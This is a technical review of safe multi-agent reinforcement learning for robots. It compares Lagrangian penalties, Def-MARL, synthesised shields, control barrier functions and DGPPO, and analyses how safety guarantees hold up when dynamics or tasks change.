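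The proof also requires a safe starting policy, because it shows only that safe policies lead to other safe ones. Gu and colleagues deliberately started their experiments with unsafe policies. They used simulated robots whose body parts were separate agents, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Both algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, soon brought the costs within their limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the harder tasks with a four-legged robot it even beat an algorithm without constraints. But MACPO's cap was 0.0065 for the walking robots and 0.001 for the robot arms, so these results don't show that a single cap would have worked for both.

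### A limit of zero

Most robotics tasks call for no collisions at all, and there the multiplier step breaks down. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, derive the reason. They describe danger with a function $h(x)$ that is positive in unsafe states $x$, and they minimise a task loss $J$, which is the negative of the reward. Under zero violation, the Lagrangian problem is

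$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_{\pi}\ J(\pi)+\lambda\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\max\{h(x^k),0\}.$$

The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is the sum of the violations, none of which can be negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Under a limit of 0.1, a robot can lower its multiplier by keeping its cost at 0.05, but under a limit of zero, even a perfect run leaves the multiplier unchanged. The violation term in the policy's gradient is proportional to $\lambda$, so it grows too, and Zhang and colleagues blame this growth for unstable training.

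Policies explore by choosing actions partly at random, so an occasional collision during training is hard to avoid, and each one permanently raises the multiplier. A large multiplier would do no harm if the policy stopped colliding for good, since it would then multiply zero. Capping the size of the gradient, as Zhang and colleagues do for every method they compare, does not help much. If $\lambda$ is 300 and the reward and cost gradients are equally large, the cap scales both down together, and the reward still accounts for only about one part in 300 of the combined gradient.

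Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same instability with single agents, and they show that it carries over to teams.

### Learning rates a million times apart

If the multiplier can only rise, a designer can keep training stable by making it rise very slowly. According to Zhang and colleagues, the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code uses a multiplier learning rate of $10^{-7}$. The same group tried larger rates in two papers, and each time reported the smallest rate at which the algorithm did not ignore safety. That rate was 0.003 in the paper above. It was 0.1, a million times the rate in the official code, in Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, which introduces DGPPO, a method that learns a control barrier function.

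Suppose the cost exceeds its limit by 1 at every update, and training lasts for 100,000 updates.

| Multiplier learning rate | Source of the rate | Total rise in the multiplier | Updates needed to raise it by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | official code | 0.01 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.001 | settings listed by Gu and colleagues | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.003 | Zhang and colleagues, first paper above | 300 | about 330 |
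| 0.1 | Zhang and colleagues, DGPPO paper | 10,000 | 10 |

In practice the excess shrinks as the policy becomes safer, so the larger totals are rough upper limits. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, however, the multiplier rises by only about 0.01 even in the worst case, from 1 to 1.01 or from 5 to 5.01. The algorithm then effectively applies a fixed penalty, and its behaviour depends on the starting value. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that MAPPO-Lagrangian avoids this sensitivity to the starting value because it adapts its multipliers. That is true of the method in principle, but not of the code with this learning rate.

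The 2021 paper doesn't make clear which version produced its results. Its list of settings gives a rate of 0.001, ten thousand times the one in the code, and a "Lagrangian coef" of 0.78, which Zhang and colleagues use as the starting value. Its pseudocode resets every multiplier to zero each time an agent begins an update. Five steps at a rate of 0.001 with an excess of 1 would raise a multiplier only to 0.005. If the published results came from the official code with a starting value of 0.78, they show that 0.78 was a good penalty weight for those robots but give little evidence about whether the multiplier can adapt to other robots.

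The two later rates also differ from each other, by a factor of 33, although the same group ran the same algorithm with similar rewards. Part of the reason may be that the papers measure collisions differently. In the DGPPO paper's tasks with lidar, a violation is the depth by which two robots overlap, which can't exceed 0.1 because each robot has a radius of 0.05. The other paper adds 0.5 to every violation in its comparable tasks, so the costs there are at least five times as large. By the scaling rule above, the learning rate should then be at least 25 times smaller. The tasks differ in other ways, so the near match with the actual factor of 33 may be partly luck.

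In a further test, Zhang and colleagues changed the constraint from the sum of all violations in an episode to the single worst one, which is smaller whenever a violation lasts several steps. On a task in which robots travel to assigned goals, none of the three learning rates then worked well, even though the robots, the goals and the definition of a collision had stayed the same. A rate of 0.1 produced an unsafe policy. Rates of 0.2 and 0.3 made training unstable and left a much higher task loss than the group's own method, and the multiplier kept growing.

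### Replacing the price with a target

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, Def-MARL, has no multiplier. It uses a standard reformulation from optimisation theory, the epigraph form, which two members of the group had earlier applied to single agents. A new variable $z$ serves as a target for the task loss, and the problem becomes to find the smallest target that a safe policy can meet:

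$$\min_{z}\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\pi}\ \max\{h(\pi),\ J(\pi)-z\}\le 0 .$$

In this formula, $h(\pi)$ is the worst value of $h$ that the policy ever reaches. The inner problem is to find, for a given target $z$, the policy that comes closest to being both safe and good enough. The outer problem is to search over $z$.

Suppose the task loss is the number of minutes a team needs to fill an order, and the fastest safe policy takes 12 minutes. With a target of 20, many policies meet both requirements. With a target of 8, every policy either has collisions or is at least four minutes late, so the maximum stays above zero. The smallest target that works is 12, and the policy that meets it solves the original problem.

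Training is more stable because the method subtracts $z$ from the task loss, so a large $z$ doesn't enlarge the gradient, whereas a multiplier scales the cost. Training makes the policy safer when the target is loose, because $h$ is then larger than $J-z$, and faster when the target is tight and $J-z$ is larger.

The solution also depends less on units. Multiplying $h$ by ten doesn't change whether it is positive, so the smallest workable target stays at 12. Measuring the task loss in seconds instead of minutes changes that target to 720, which the search can find without manual adjustment if its range includes 720.

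During training, the algorithm draws targets at random from a set range and gives them to the policy network as an extra input, so that one network learns how to act under many targets. The target shrinks as a run proceeds:

$$z^{k+1}=z^k-l(x^k,u^k),$$

where $l$ is the task loss at step $k$ and $u^k$ the joint action. A team that aims for 12 minutes and has used five has seven left, in the same way that a contact budget runs down over a shift. Keeping this count lets the algorithm learn from one step to the next like ordinary reinforcement learning.

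The search for the smallest target takes place while the robots are running. It would normally need to know the whole team's task loss, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the robots can divide the work. Each learns a function $V^h_i$ that predicts, from its own observations, the worst value of $h$ it will meet under a given target. It then finds the smallest target $z_i$ for which this prediction is not positive, and the team adopts the largest of these:

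$$z=\max_i z_i,\qquad z_i=\min\{z' : V^h_i(o_i;\pi(\cdot,z'))\le 0\}.$$

A robot in open space might be safe with a target of 9 minutes, while one in a crowded aisle needs 12. The team uses 12 for both, because the looser target doesn't endanger the robot in open space.

In theory the robots have to exchange their values of $z_i$, but in most experiments each robot used only its own. Across six tasks, the safety rate (the share of robots that stay safe for the whole trajectory) was 97.9% to 99.0% without the exchange and 96.9% to 99.0% with it. The proof of optimality doesn't apply without the exchange, but with three robots the loss was too small to see.

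### One set of settings on eight tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on eight tasks. Six used a simple simulator in which three robots travelled to goals, spread out, formed shapes or passed through a corridor, and two used running robots from the Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo benchmark. They compared it with fixed penalties of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 and with MAPPO-Lagrangian, first with multipliers that started at 1 or 5 and barely moved, then with a higher learning rate of 0.003. They trained each method with three random seeds and tested the result from 32 starting positions.

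Each baseline did well on some tasks and poorly on others. With a penalty of 0.02 or a multiplier of 1, the task loss was generally low but violations were frequent. With a penalty of 0.5 or a multiplier of 5, the robots were safe but achieved much less.

In the corridor task, three robots have to pass through a gap too narrow for two side by side and cover three goals. Under the two low weights, the team left one robot behind, which reduced the risk of collision but left one goal uncovered. Under the two high weights, the robots stayed safe but ignored the goals. Each time, training converged on a solution to a different problem from the one the designer intended. With Def-MARL, the robots covered all three goals.

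On all eight tasks, Def-MARL combined a safety rate close to that of the most conservative baselines with a task loss close to that of the most aggressive ones. Its training curves were also smoother than those of MAPPO-Lagrangian with the higher learning rate. However, it didn't achieve zero violation. Three seeds, 32 starting positions and three robots make 288 robot trajectories per task, so a safety rate of 97.9% means about six were unsafe. Those six came from between two and six of the 96 runs.

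The claim of constant hyperparameters also has exceptions. One network has two layers in one task and one in the others, and the length of training varies. More importantly, the upper limit of the target range, $z_{\max}$, depends on the task. In the simple simulator, the researchers calculate it from the longest possible distances and the largest possible actions. For the running robots, they first train a team without constraints, record the largest task loss and double it. Setting $z_{\max}$ therefore still takes some knowledge of each task's scale, but an engineer can compute the value.

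Def-MARL also tolerates errors in $z_{\max}$ fairly well. When robots had to spread out to cover goals, halving $z_{\max}$ or raising it by half kept the safety rate between 98% and 99% and left the task loss almost unchanged. Doubling it raised the loss from 0.162 to 0.228 because training spent too much time on targets far from the useful ones. Cutting it to a quarter lowered the safety rate to 93.8% because the right target sometimes lay outside the range.

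A safety margin matters more. The robots accept a target only if the predicted danger is below zero by a margin $\xi$. On the line-forming task, a margin of 0.5 gave a safety rate of 100%. Removing the margin lowered the safety rate to 93.4% and reduced task loss by about a fifth. The researchers used 0.4 throughout.

The DGPPO paper repeated the comparison in seven other environments and three simulators, and again the penalties and multipliers that worked in one environment failed in another. Zhang and colleagues also tried raising the penalty in stages during training. On the line-forming task, this made teams of five robots mostly safe, but not teams of seven, so a setting can fail when only the team size changes.

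Both papers come from one group, which has an interest in promoting its own methods, and both use the group's reimplementation of MAPPO-Lagrangian. The group also tested only a few values of each weight. An engineer who tuned the penalty separately for each task would do better than these baselines, perhaps much better, so the gap measures how much performance is lost by not tuning. How much that loss matters depends on where training happens. A penalty run took about five hours on one graphics card, so trying ten weights in a simulator is practical. With real robots, every badly chosen weight means more collisions.

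The team trained new networks from scratch on each of the eight tasks, so the results are evidence about reusing an algorithm, not about how a policy trained to form lines would behave in the corridor.

Zhang and colleagues tested reusing a policy once. They trained eight robots to reach assigned goals, then ran the same policy without further training on teams of 32, 128 and 512, which had safety rates of 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.5%. The task was the same, and the researchers enlarged the area to keep the density constant, so each robot had about as many neighbours as in training. Training was limited to 16 robots because its centralised part ran out of memory.

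They also flew small Crazyflie drones. Three drones passed through a corridor and covered their goals in all 16 trials, and seven drones did so in all nine. In a second task, two drones kept a moving target in view and stayed safe in all 16 trials. For comparison, they used model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead with a model of the drones. It succeeded in 62.5% of corridor trials when each drone planned for itself. A central planner never succeeded until the researchers assigned each drone a goal, after which it succeeded in 87.5% of trials.

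The flights did not test any Lagrangian or penalty method, so they provide no evidence about the multiplier problem. Sixteen successes in a row are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence. The policy chose accelerations, a laptop converted them into target positions and speeds, and a conventional controller on each drone followed those targets. This arrangement probably hid many of the differences between a real drone and a simulated one. The method makes no allowance for noise, disturbances or delayed messages, and its safety guarantee holds only if training produces the optimal policy and an error-free predictor of danger.

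## Shields and barrier functions built for one system

Lagrangian methods and Def-MARL train a policy to be safe, so the policy's safety depends on how well training went. A shield checks every action at run time and can prevent collisions even before the policy has learned anything. Its safety doesn't depend on a penalty weight, and designers can often prove that it works. But the proof assumes particular robots in a particular building, and an engineer who moves the shield elsewhere has to work out many of those assumptions again.

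### Computing a shield from a written rule

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) adapts a single-agent shielding technique to teams. The designer writes a safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, or eventually, be true. The designer also writes a coarse model of the environment, which only has to describe how joint actions change the things the rule refers to. In the paper's running example, two agents move along a row of six cells, and the model tracks only the distance between them. The rule forbids a distance of zero and any joint action that makes two neighbours collide, such as swapping places. The model can leave out goals and rewards because the agents learn about those.

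A program then combines the rule and the model into a game between the environment and the team. In each round, the environment presents an observation and the team chooses a joint action. The team loses if it reaches a forbidden state. To solve the game, the program starts with all the states that the rule allows. It deletes every state where, for some observation, no joint action would keep the game inside the set, and repeats this until there are none left to delete. The team can stay safe forever from any state that remains.

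At run time, the shield allows a joint action if it leads to one of the remaining states. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and penalises each agent whose action it changed. For instance, if one agent stands still and its neighbour tries to enter the same cell, the shield makes the neighbour stay where it is and subtracts 1 from the neighbour's reward.

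The deletions matter when robots can't stop immediately. Suppose a robot on a polished floor slides one extra cell after each move, and another robot is parked two cells ahead of it. If the first robot moves into the free cell between them, it will slide into the parked robot whatever it does next. If the model includes the slide, the program deletes that state and the shield blocks the move. A shield built for a hall with a rougher floor has no slide in its model, so it allows the move, and its safety proof remains correct only for the rougher floor.

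Once the model is correct, recomputing a small shield is quick. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues synthesised every shield in their experiments within two minutes. Most of the work in a new hall would be noticing that the floor is different and describing how.

The first tests of the method used four grid maps with two agents each. Without a shield, a multi-agent learning algorithm called CQ-learning averaged 0.2 to 0.9 collisions in evaluation. With a shield, it had no collisions in training or evaluation, and on three of the four maps the agents also reached their targets in fewer steps. Raising the penalty for collisions instead of using a shield never guaranteed safety with a simpler algorithm, and on two maps the agents stopped pursuing their targets.

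The shield needs only the agents' states and proposed actions, so it works with any learning algorithm. However, a change to the robots or the building may require a new shield.

### Why joint shields stop at two agents

Each agent in these grids has five actions: stay, up, down, left and right. Two agents have 25 joint actions, three have 125, and ten have 9,765,625. The number of joint positions grows faster. On a map with 20 cells, three agents have 8,000 joint positions and ten have about ten trillion. The program has to handle both joint actions and joint positions, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues failed to synthesise a joint shield for more than two agents on their maps.

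They covered the map with several local shields, each responsible for a small block of cells. An agent that crosses a border requests permission from one shield to leave and from the next to join. These requests raise each agent's possible actions from five to seven, so a block that holds up to three agents has 343 joint actions. That number depends on how many agents a block must handle and stays the same if the team grows from ten to a hundred.

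With 3-by-3 blocks, the two-agent teams again had no collisions. The researchers also tested four agents in an open area, using 5-by-5 blocks and another learning algorithm, MADDPG. Over 20,000 training episodes, the shielded teams had no collisions, while the unshielded teams had about 207 when their paths crossed and about 14,400 when they had to swap sides.

Splitting the shield can lower performance. If a neighbouring shield blocks an agent from entering, the agent has to wait, even when a joint shield might have found a quicker solution by moving another agent. On three maps, rewards were only 0.1 to 5 points lower than under the joint shield, but on the fourth the average reward fell from 74 to 38. In the four-agent task where the teams swapped sides, the unshielded team also earned more than the shielded one, but it had many collisions.

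Local shields also need more problem-specific design. The researchers chose the blocks by hand, using what they knew about each problem, and left automatic methods for future work. The scheme needs a default action that is always safe, which in a grid world is staying put. A loaded forklift at full speed has no such action, so an engineer would have to add its speed to the model, which makes the model larger.

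Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, note that the computation needed for synthesis grows exponentially with the size of the abstract model, while a coarse model can make the shield overly cautious. If a cell is two metres wide and the rule forbids two robots in one cell, a robot may have to wait even when there is room for both. Smaller cells would fix this, but halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells and, with three robots, multiplies the number of joint positions by 64.

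### A barrier function for braking

A control barrier function avoids the grid and works with continuous positions and speeds. The discrete-time definition that Zhang and colleagues use in the DGPPO paper considers a function $B$ of the state $x$ that is positive in every unsafe state. It is a barrier function if, wherever $B(x_t)\le 0$, the robot has at least one action for which

$$B(x_{t+1})-B(x_t)+\alpha\big(B(x_t)\big)\le 0 .$$

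Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$ that limits how fast the robot may approach danger. The DGPPO experiments use $\alpha(B)=0.3B$, so the condition becomes $B(x_{t+1})\le 0.7\,B(x_t)$. The robot can therefore use up at most 30% of its remaining margin in one step, for example by moving from $B=-1$ to $B=-0.7$. If it starts with $B\le 0$ and always meets the condition, $B$ never becomes positive.

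Take a robot that drives straight at a wall. It is $y$ metres away, moves at $v$ metres per second and can brake at up to $b$ metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2b)$, which suggests the function

$$B(y,v)=\frac{v^2}{2b}-y .$$

$B$ is negative when the robot has more room than it needs to stop. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance the robot covers, so $B$ stays constant. Since $\alpha(B)\le 0$ whenever $B\le 0$, full braking always meets the condition, and $B$ is a valid barrier function.

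The same function can fail on a robot with weaker brakes. Suppose the designer assumed $b=2$, but the new robot can manage only 1. At 2 metres per second and 1.5 metres from the wall, $B$ is $4/4-1.5=-0.5$, which counts as safe. But the new robot needs 2 metres to stop, so even if it brakes fully and immediately, it will hit the wall at 1 metre per second.

With steps of a tenth of a second and $\alpha(B)=0.3B$, full braking meets the condition for the first three steps, but no available action meets it at the fourth. By then the robot has about 0.95 metres left and needs about 1.45 to stop, so the crash is already unavoidable when the condition first becomes impossible to meet.

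A barrier function fails only on robots with weaker brakes than it was designed for. A function designed for $b=1$ is also valid for a robot with stronger brakes, because that robot can always brake more gently than its maximum. However, it makes the robot drive more slowly than necessary. With 1 metre of free space, the stronger robot could safely drive at 2 metres per second, but the function for weak brakes limits it to 1.4. A company with mixed robots could therefore use the function for the weakest brakes everywhere and accept slower deliveries.

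Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, build in a margin of this kind for simulated warehouse robots that meet at a crossing. Their robots can brake at 3.4 metres per second squared, but the barrier function assumes only 30% of that. At 3 metres per second, it allows 4.4 metres for stopping instead of 1.3.

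Even so, in some states no action meets the barrier condition because braking is limited. The controller therefore allows a bounded violation, and the designer enlarges the safety margin to compensate. Rostomyan and colleagues prove that a heavier penalty on violations can't remove the part of the violation caused by limited braking. An engineer with a new fleet would have to recalculate the bound and the margin.

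With several robots, a fault in one can make its neighbours' barrier functions wrong. Two robots driving toward each other, each at 2 metres per second and with $b=2$, need a gap of 2 metres to stop without colliding. If one robot's brakes weaken so that its $b$ falls to 1, the pair needs 3 metres, and the healthy robot's function is wrong even though that robot has not changed.

### What an engineer has to supply again

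Designers usually turn a barrier function into a shield by wrapping it around an existing policy, called the nominal policy. If the nominal policy proposes the action $u_{\text{nom}}$, the filter computes

$$\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad B(f(x,u))-B(x)+\alpha(B(x))\le 0 ,$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the next state. It changes the proposed action as little as the condition allows.

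The filter can't compute its answer without knowing the dynamics, $f$. In continuous time, the condition is linear in the action for many robots, so a computer can solve the problem quickly. Rostomyan and colleagues report an average of 1.4 milliseconds for two robots. In discrete time, the condition can be nonlinear, which makes the problem much harder.

The engineer also needs a valid $B$. If brakes had no limit, the braking function would work with any value of $b$, because the robot could always brake at exactly that rate. Real limits make most candidate functions invalid, and a filter with an invalid function can reach states where its problem has no solution. Garg and colleagues write that there is no general method for finding a barrier function for an arbitrary multi-agent system. Distance-based functions can work for vehicles with simple dynamics. For systems whose equations are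 polynomials, an optimisation program can search for a barrier function, but the computation required grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials.

Outside robotics, a barrier function can be even more specific to one system. In *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026), agents visit the nodes of a network before uncertainty about any node grows too large. The barrier function is a threshold minus the highest estimated uncertainty. The threshold equals the number of time steps in training and testing, so a longer run would change it. A warehouse robot could not use either the function or the threshold.

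Finally, a filter only corrects actions, so somebody must supply a nominal policy that already does the task. A simple controller can drive a robot to a goal, but a policy for several robots pushing a box is much harder to supply, because the forces change each time a robot touches the box. Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard controllers either suit only simple systems or require full knowledge of the dynamics. An engineer who moves a filter from driving to box-pushing may therefore have to solve most of the new task before the filter is useful.

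### Robots that stop and never start again

A filter that works exactly as designed can still prevent robots from finishing their task. Suppose two robots meet head-on, and each has its goal behind the other. The first robot's nominal policy outputs the velocity $(1,0)$, straight ahead. Once the robots are at the minimum distance, the filter blocks any forward motion. It returns the closest permitted velocity, $(0,0)$, so the robot stops, and the other robot stops for the same reason. If the goal were slightly to one side, the policy might output $(1,0.1)$. The filter would then return $(0,0.1)$, and the robot would begin to slide past.

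Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, define deadlock as a state in which the filter outputs zero while the nominal policy still commands motion. They prove that two robots lined up with their goals, as in this example, always deadlock, even if one nominal policy is much more aggressive than the other. Three real wheeled robots also deadlocked, stopping short of their goals until somebody intervened by hand.

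Small random pushes can free the robots, but Grover and colleagues note that nothing guarantees they won't get stuck again. They designed a decentralised procedure that provably resolves the deadlock, and tested it with two and three robots. An earlier paper, *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019), found that the complexity of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots.

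Deadlock makes it easy to misjudge whether a filter has transferred, because robots that stand still have a safety rate of 100%. If the second warehouse has narrower aisles and robots meet head-on more often, deliveries could stop entirely, and an evaluator who counts only collisions would still conclude that the filter works perfectly there.

Rostomyan and colleagues rule out deadlock in advance. Their controller sets a preference for which robot in each pair should yield. They prove that the robots can't all get stuck if one of them has precedence over every other and all the nominal controllers accelerate from a standstill. The simulations used two robots. In one, the robot with precedence broke down before the crossing, and the other went first. The proof covers a central controller and straight corridors that cross at one point, so a hall with shelves and curved routes would need a different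 argument.

Learned barrier functions have had the same problem. GCBF+, an earlier method from the group behind DGPPO, still requires known dynamics and a nominal policy. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ as its controller and leaves obstacles out of its analysis of larger teams because of known deadlocks. Warehouses consist mostly of obstacles, so the analysis omits the case that would matter most to a warehouse operator.

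### Learning the barrier function and the policy together

DGPPO removes the need for both a nominal policy and known dynamics. It starts from a function $h$ that is positive in unsafe states, such as the required distance between two robots minus their actual distance. For a given policy, Zhang and colleagues define

$$V(x)=\max_{k\ge 0} h(x_k),\qquad x_0=x,$$

the worst value of $h$ that the policy will ever reach from state $x$. They prove that $V$ is a barrier function. As the policy runs, the worst value still to come can stay the same or fall, but it can't rise. So $V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)\le 0$, and wherever $V\le 0$ the term $\alpha(V)$ isn't positive either.

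For the braking robot, let $h=-y$, so that danger begins at the wall, and let the policy always brake fully. The robot is closest to the wall when it stops, at a distance of $y-v^2/(2b)$. The worst value of $h$ is therefore $v^2/(2b)-y$, the same function as before. If the brakes are weaker, the robot stops closer to the wall, and an algorithm that learns $V$ from recorded runs produces the function for the weaker brakes without anyone measuring $b$.

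During training, the algorithm collects two sets of runs with the current policy. In the first, the policy chooses actions partly at random, as is usual in reinforcement learning, and the algorithm uses these runs to improve the policy. In the second, the policy always takes its most likely action, and the algorithm uses these runs to learn $V$. When Zhang and colleagues learned $V$ from the first set instead, both safety and task performance got worse.

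The algorithm then checks each recorded step against the barrier condition. If the step meets the condition, the algorithm updates the policy to do the task better; otherwise, the update reduces the violation. This needs only the recorded states before and after the step, so nobody has to write down the dynamics.

A simpler alternative is to work on the task only when the policy's average violation over all the states it visits is zero. In a test on one task, this produced safe policies that did the task badly, because a single violation anywhere stopped progress on the task. Another alternative, which let safety margins at some steps offset violations at others, produced unsafe policies.

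The method changes what an engineer has to supply for a new system:

| Method | Dynamics | Safety requirement | Nominal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised shield | coarse model | rule in temporal logic | not needed, since agents can learn inside the shield |
| Hand-made barrier filter | exact equations | valid barrier function | needed |
| GCBF+ | exact equations | definition of unsafe states | needed |
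| DGPPO | simulator for training | danger function $h$ | not needed |

Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO in seven environments across three simulation engines. In four, robots with lidar (laser distance sensors) avoided obstacles and each other while driving to assigned goals, covering a set of goals, forming a line, or reaching goals with bicycle-like steering. In two others, robots inside a box pushed it to a target. In the last, the robots turned a heavy bar to a given angle while keeping it out of a forbidden range. The researchers used teams of three robots and the same numbers of random seeds and starting positions as in the Def-MARL tests.

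DGPPO used the same hyperparameters throughout, while the penalty and Lagrangian baselines needed different settings in different environments. DGPPO's safety rate was close to 100% in every environment, and it did the task better than any other method with a similar safety rate. The methods ranked the same on two further tasks with simulated running robots.

DGPPO collects twice as much data per update as the baselines, which could explain part of its lead. The DGPPO paper tests this on the bar-turning task by doubling the data for the three best baselines. The effect was inconsistent. For example, the baseline with a penalty of 0.02 did better with larger batches but worse with longer training. DGPPO stayed ahead in both cases.

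The seven environments have similar task losses and constraints. In all of them, the task loss adds 0.01 per unit of distance (or angle) from the target and 0.001 for not having reached it, and $h$ measures how far the robots or their load are inside a forbidden zone. A fixed penalty is most likely to fail when the scales of the loss and $h$ change, and here they changed little. The baselines' failures are therefore more striking, but using the same DGPPO settings in all seven environments is a weaker test than using them on seven unrelated tasks would have been. The running robots are a better test in this respect, because their reward is forward speed.

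An experiment that varied DGPPO's main weight, $\nu$, gives some indirect evidence about how the method handles a change of scale. The weight multiplies the violation of the barrier condition, so doubling it has much the same effect on the policy update as measuring danger in units half as large. On the goal-covering task, values from 1 to 6 led to the same final task loss, though larger values slowed training and a value of 1 made the policy less safe. DGPPO therefore probably tolerates scales that differ by a factor of a few, but the experiment did not test the differences of a hundredfold or more that can occur between fields.

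Varying the parameter $a$ in $\alpha(B)=aB$ strictly between 0 and 1 also made no significant difference. At 0, where the policy may not use up any of its margin, the robots were too cautious to do the task well. At 1.2 they were unsafe, as the theory predicts, because the condition then allows a robot to use up more than its whole margin in one step.

Zhang and colleagues also measured what the learned barrier function contributes. On one of the box-pushing tasks, they replaced $V$ with $h$, a common shortcut when designing a barrier function by hand, and the safety rate was about 15% lower. Removing the barrier condition and penalising only entry into unsafe states did even worse. The shortcut may have done worse than $V$ because $h$ can leave out information that matters for safety. In the braking robot example, $h=-y$ ignores speed, so a robot that can no longer stop in time still counts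 as safe. But $h$ is a crude choice, and an expert's function that included speed and braking limits would probably have lowered the safety rate less.

In a separate demonstration, a robot had to get around a large obstacle. With GCBF+, the robot stopped behind the obstacle, because stopping was the smallest safe change to the nominal policy's action at that moment. With DGPPO, it drove around, because DGPPO's training minimises the task loss over the whole run. The demonstration covers only one robot in one scene, and the DGPPO paper does not prove that its policies avoid deadlock.

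The safety guarantee holds only if the policy meets the barrier condition in every state, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve by learning. The program that synthesises a shield examines every state in its model, whereas DGPPO learns only from the states visited in training. In their survey, Garg and colleagues likewise say that shields provide guarantees in practice, but learned barrier functions provide them only in theory. Three of the survey's five authors also worked on DGPPO, so this criticism comes partly from the method's own developers. Zhang and colleagues also say they haven't considered random dynamics, such as a floor that is slippery only some of the time.

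The algorithm transfers well in these experiments. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses it for drones that carry a load together, training new policies in simulation before flying them on real drones. The trained networks can also control far more robots than they trained with, provided the robots are no more crowded. But DGPPO uses the barrier function only during training, so the policy runs without a filter. If the brakes wear out later, nothing checks the policy's actions against the new stopping distance. Someone would have to notice the wear and retrain the policy in a simulator with the worn brakes, and each training run took about 12 hours on the researchers' computer.

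## Trained policies in environments with changed dynamics

When a robot's brakes wear out, its trained policy doesn't change, but the same actions have different consequences. The expected cost that engineers measured in the simulator no longer applies, and the new one could be anything from slightly higher to disastrous. A short calculation gives an upper limit on the change, and experiments with virtual diabetes patients and simulated vehicle networks give some idea of how large the loss is in practice.

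### What a met constraint covers

A policy's expected cost depends on the environment's dynamics and on the states in which runs begin. If a policy meets a cost limit of 0.1 in training, its average cost is at most 0.1 over runs with the same dynamics and distribution of starting states, but it may exceed 0.1 if either changes.

Even a change of starting state can cause accidents. In an early study, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on small grid maps with one goal cell and one lava cell. The test maps had the same rules and dynamics but different layouts. Agents trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, on 1,000 maps still walked into lava on some test maps, and agents could fail this way even when they performed perfectly in training.

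Two changes to DQN reduced accidents on these maps. One averaged the estimates of nine separately trained networks. The other added a blocker, a classifier that learned from accidents in training to recognise actions that lead straight into lava. However, with more than 100 training maps, agents with a blocker reached the goal less often than plain DQN agents, possibly because it blocked too many safe actions.

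Averaging several agents did not significantly reduce accidents in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to jump over lava. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because an agent in CoinRun dies a few steps after its mistake, when it is already in mid-air. Disagreement between the networks helped to predict a fall one step ahead, but was less helpful ten steps ahead. A blocker that recognises only the last step before an accident acts too late, as does a barrier function that ignores braking distance.

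### How far the cost can move

Suppose the dynamics change from $P$ to $P'$ while the policy stays the same. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between the old and new next-state distributions, over all states and actions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If $\varepsilon=0.001$, the probability of any event at the next step, from any given state and action, changes by at most 0.1 percentage points.

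Let $J$ and $J'$ be the expected discounted costs under the old and new dynamics, and let $c_{\max}$ be the largest possible cost per step. To compare $J$ with $J'$, imagine a robot that runs under the new dynamics for its first $t$ transitions and under the old ones afterward. Its expected discounted cost is $J$ when $t=0$ and approaches $J'$ as $t$ grows.

Raising $t$ by one changes a single transition. After that transition, the robot is back under the old dynamics, where its expected future cost lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ from one next state to another can therefore change the expected future cost by at most $\varepsilon c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Discounting multiplies this by $\gamma^{t+1}$. Adding up the changes for every $t$ gives

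$$|J'-J|\le\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\frac{\varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}=\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $c_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is 9.9, which is 99 times the warehouse robot's limit of 0.1. The largest possible cost is 100. If only the distribution of starting states shifted by 0.001, the cost could change by at most 0.1, because that shift happens once per run, while a change in the dynamics can take effect at every step.

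A robot can come close to this worst-case bound. Suppose the old dynamics never cause a contact, but under the new ones the robot has a one in a thousand chance per step of wedging itself against a shelf, where it stays in contact for good. Its expected cost is then about 9.0. If it instead bumps the shelf for one step and drives on, the expected cost is about 0.1. The dynamics have changed by the same amount in both cases, but the cost is 90 times higher in the first because the robot stays in contact after the mistake. Even the milder outcome would roughly double the cost of a policy that was already at a limit of 0.1.

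The shifts add up across a team. If each of six robots has a shift of 0.001 and they slip independently, the distribution of the team's next state can shift by almost 0.006, which raises the bound on each robot's cost to about 59. A robot's partners are also part of its dynamics, so a change in their behaviour has the same effect as a change in the floor.

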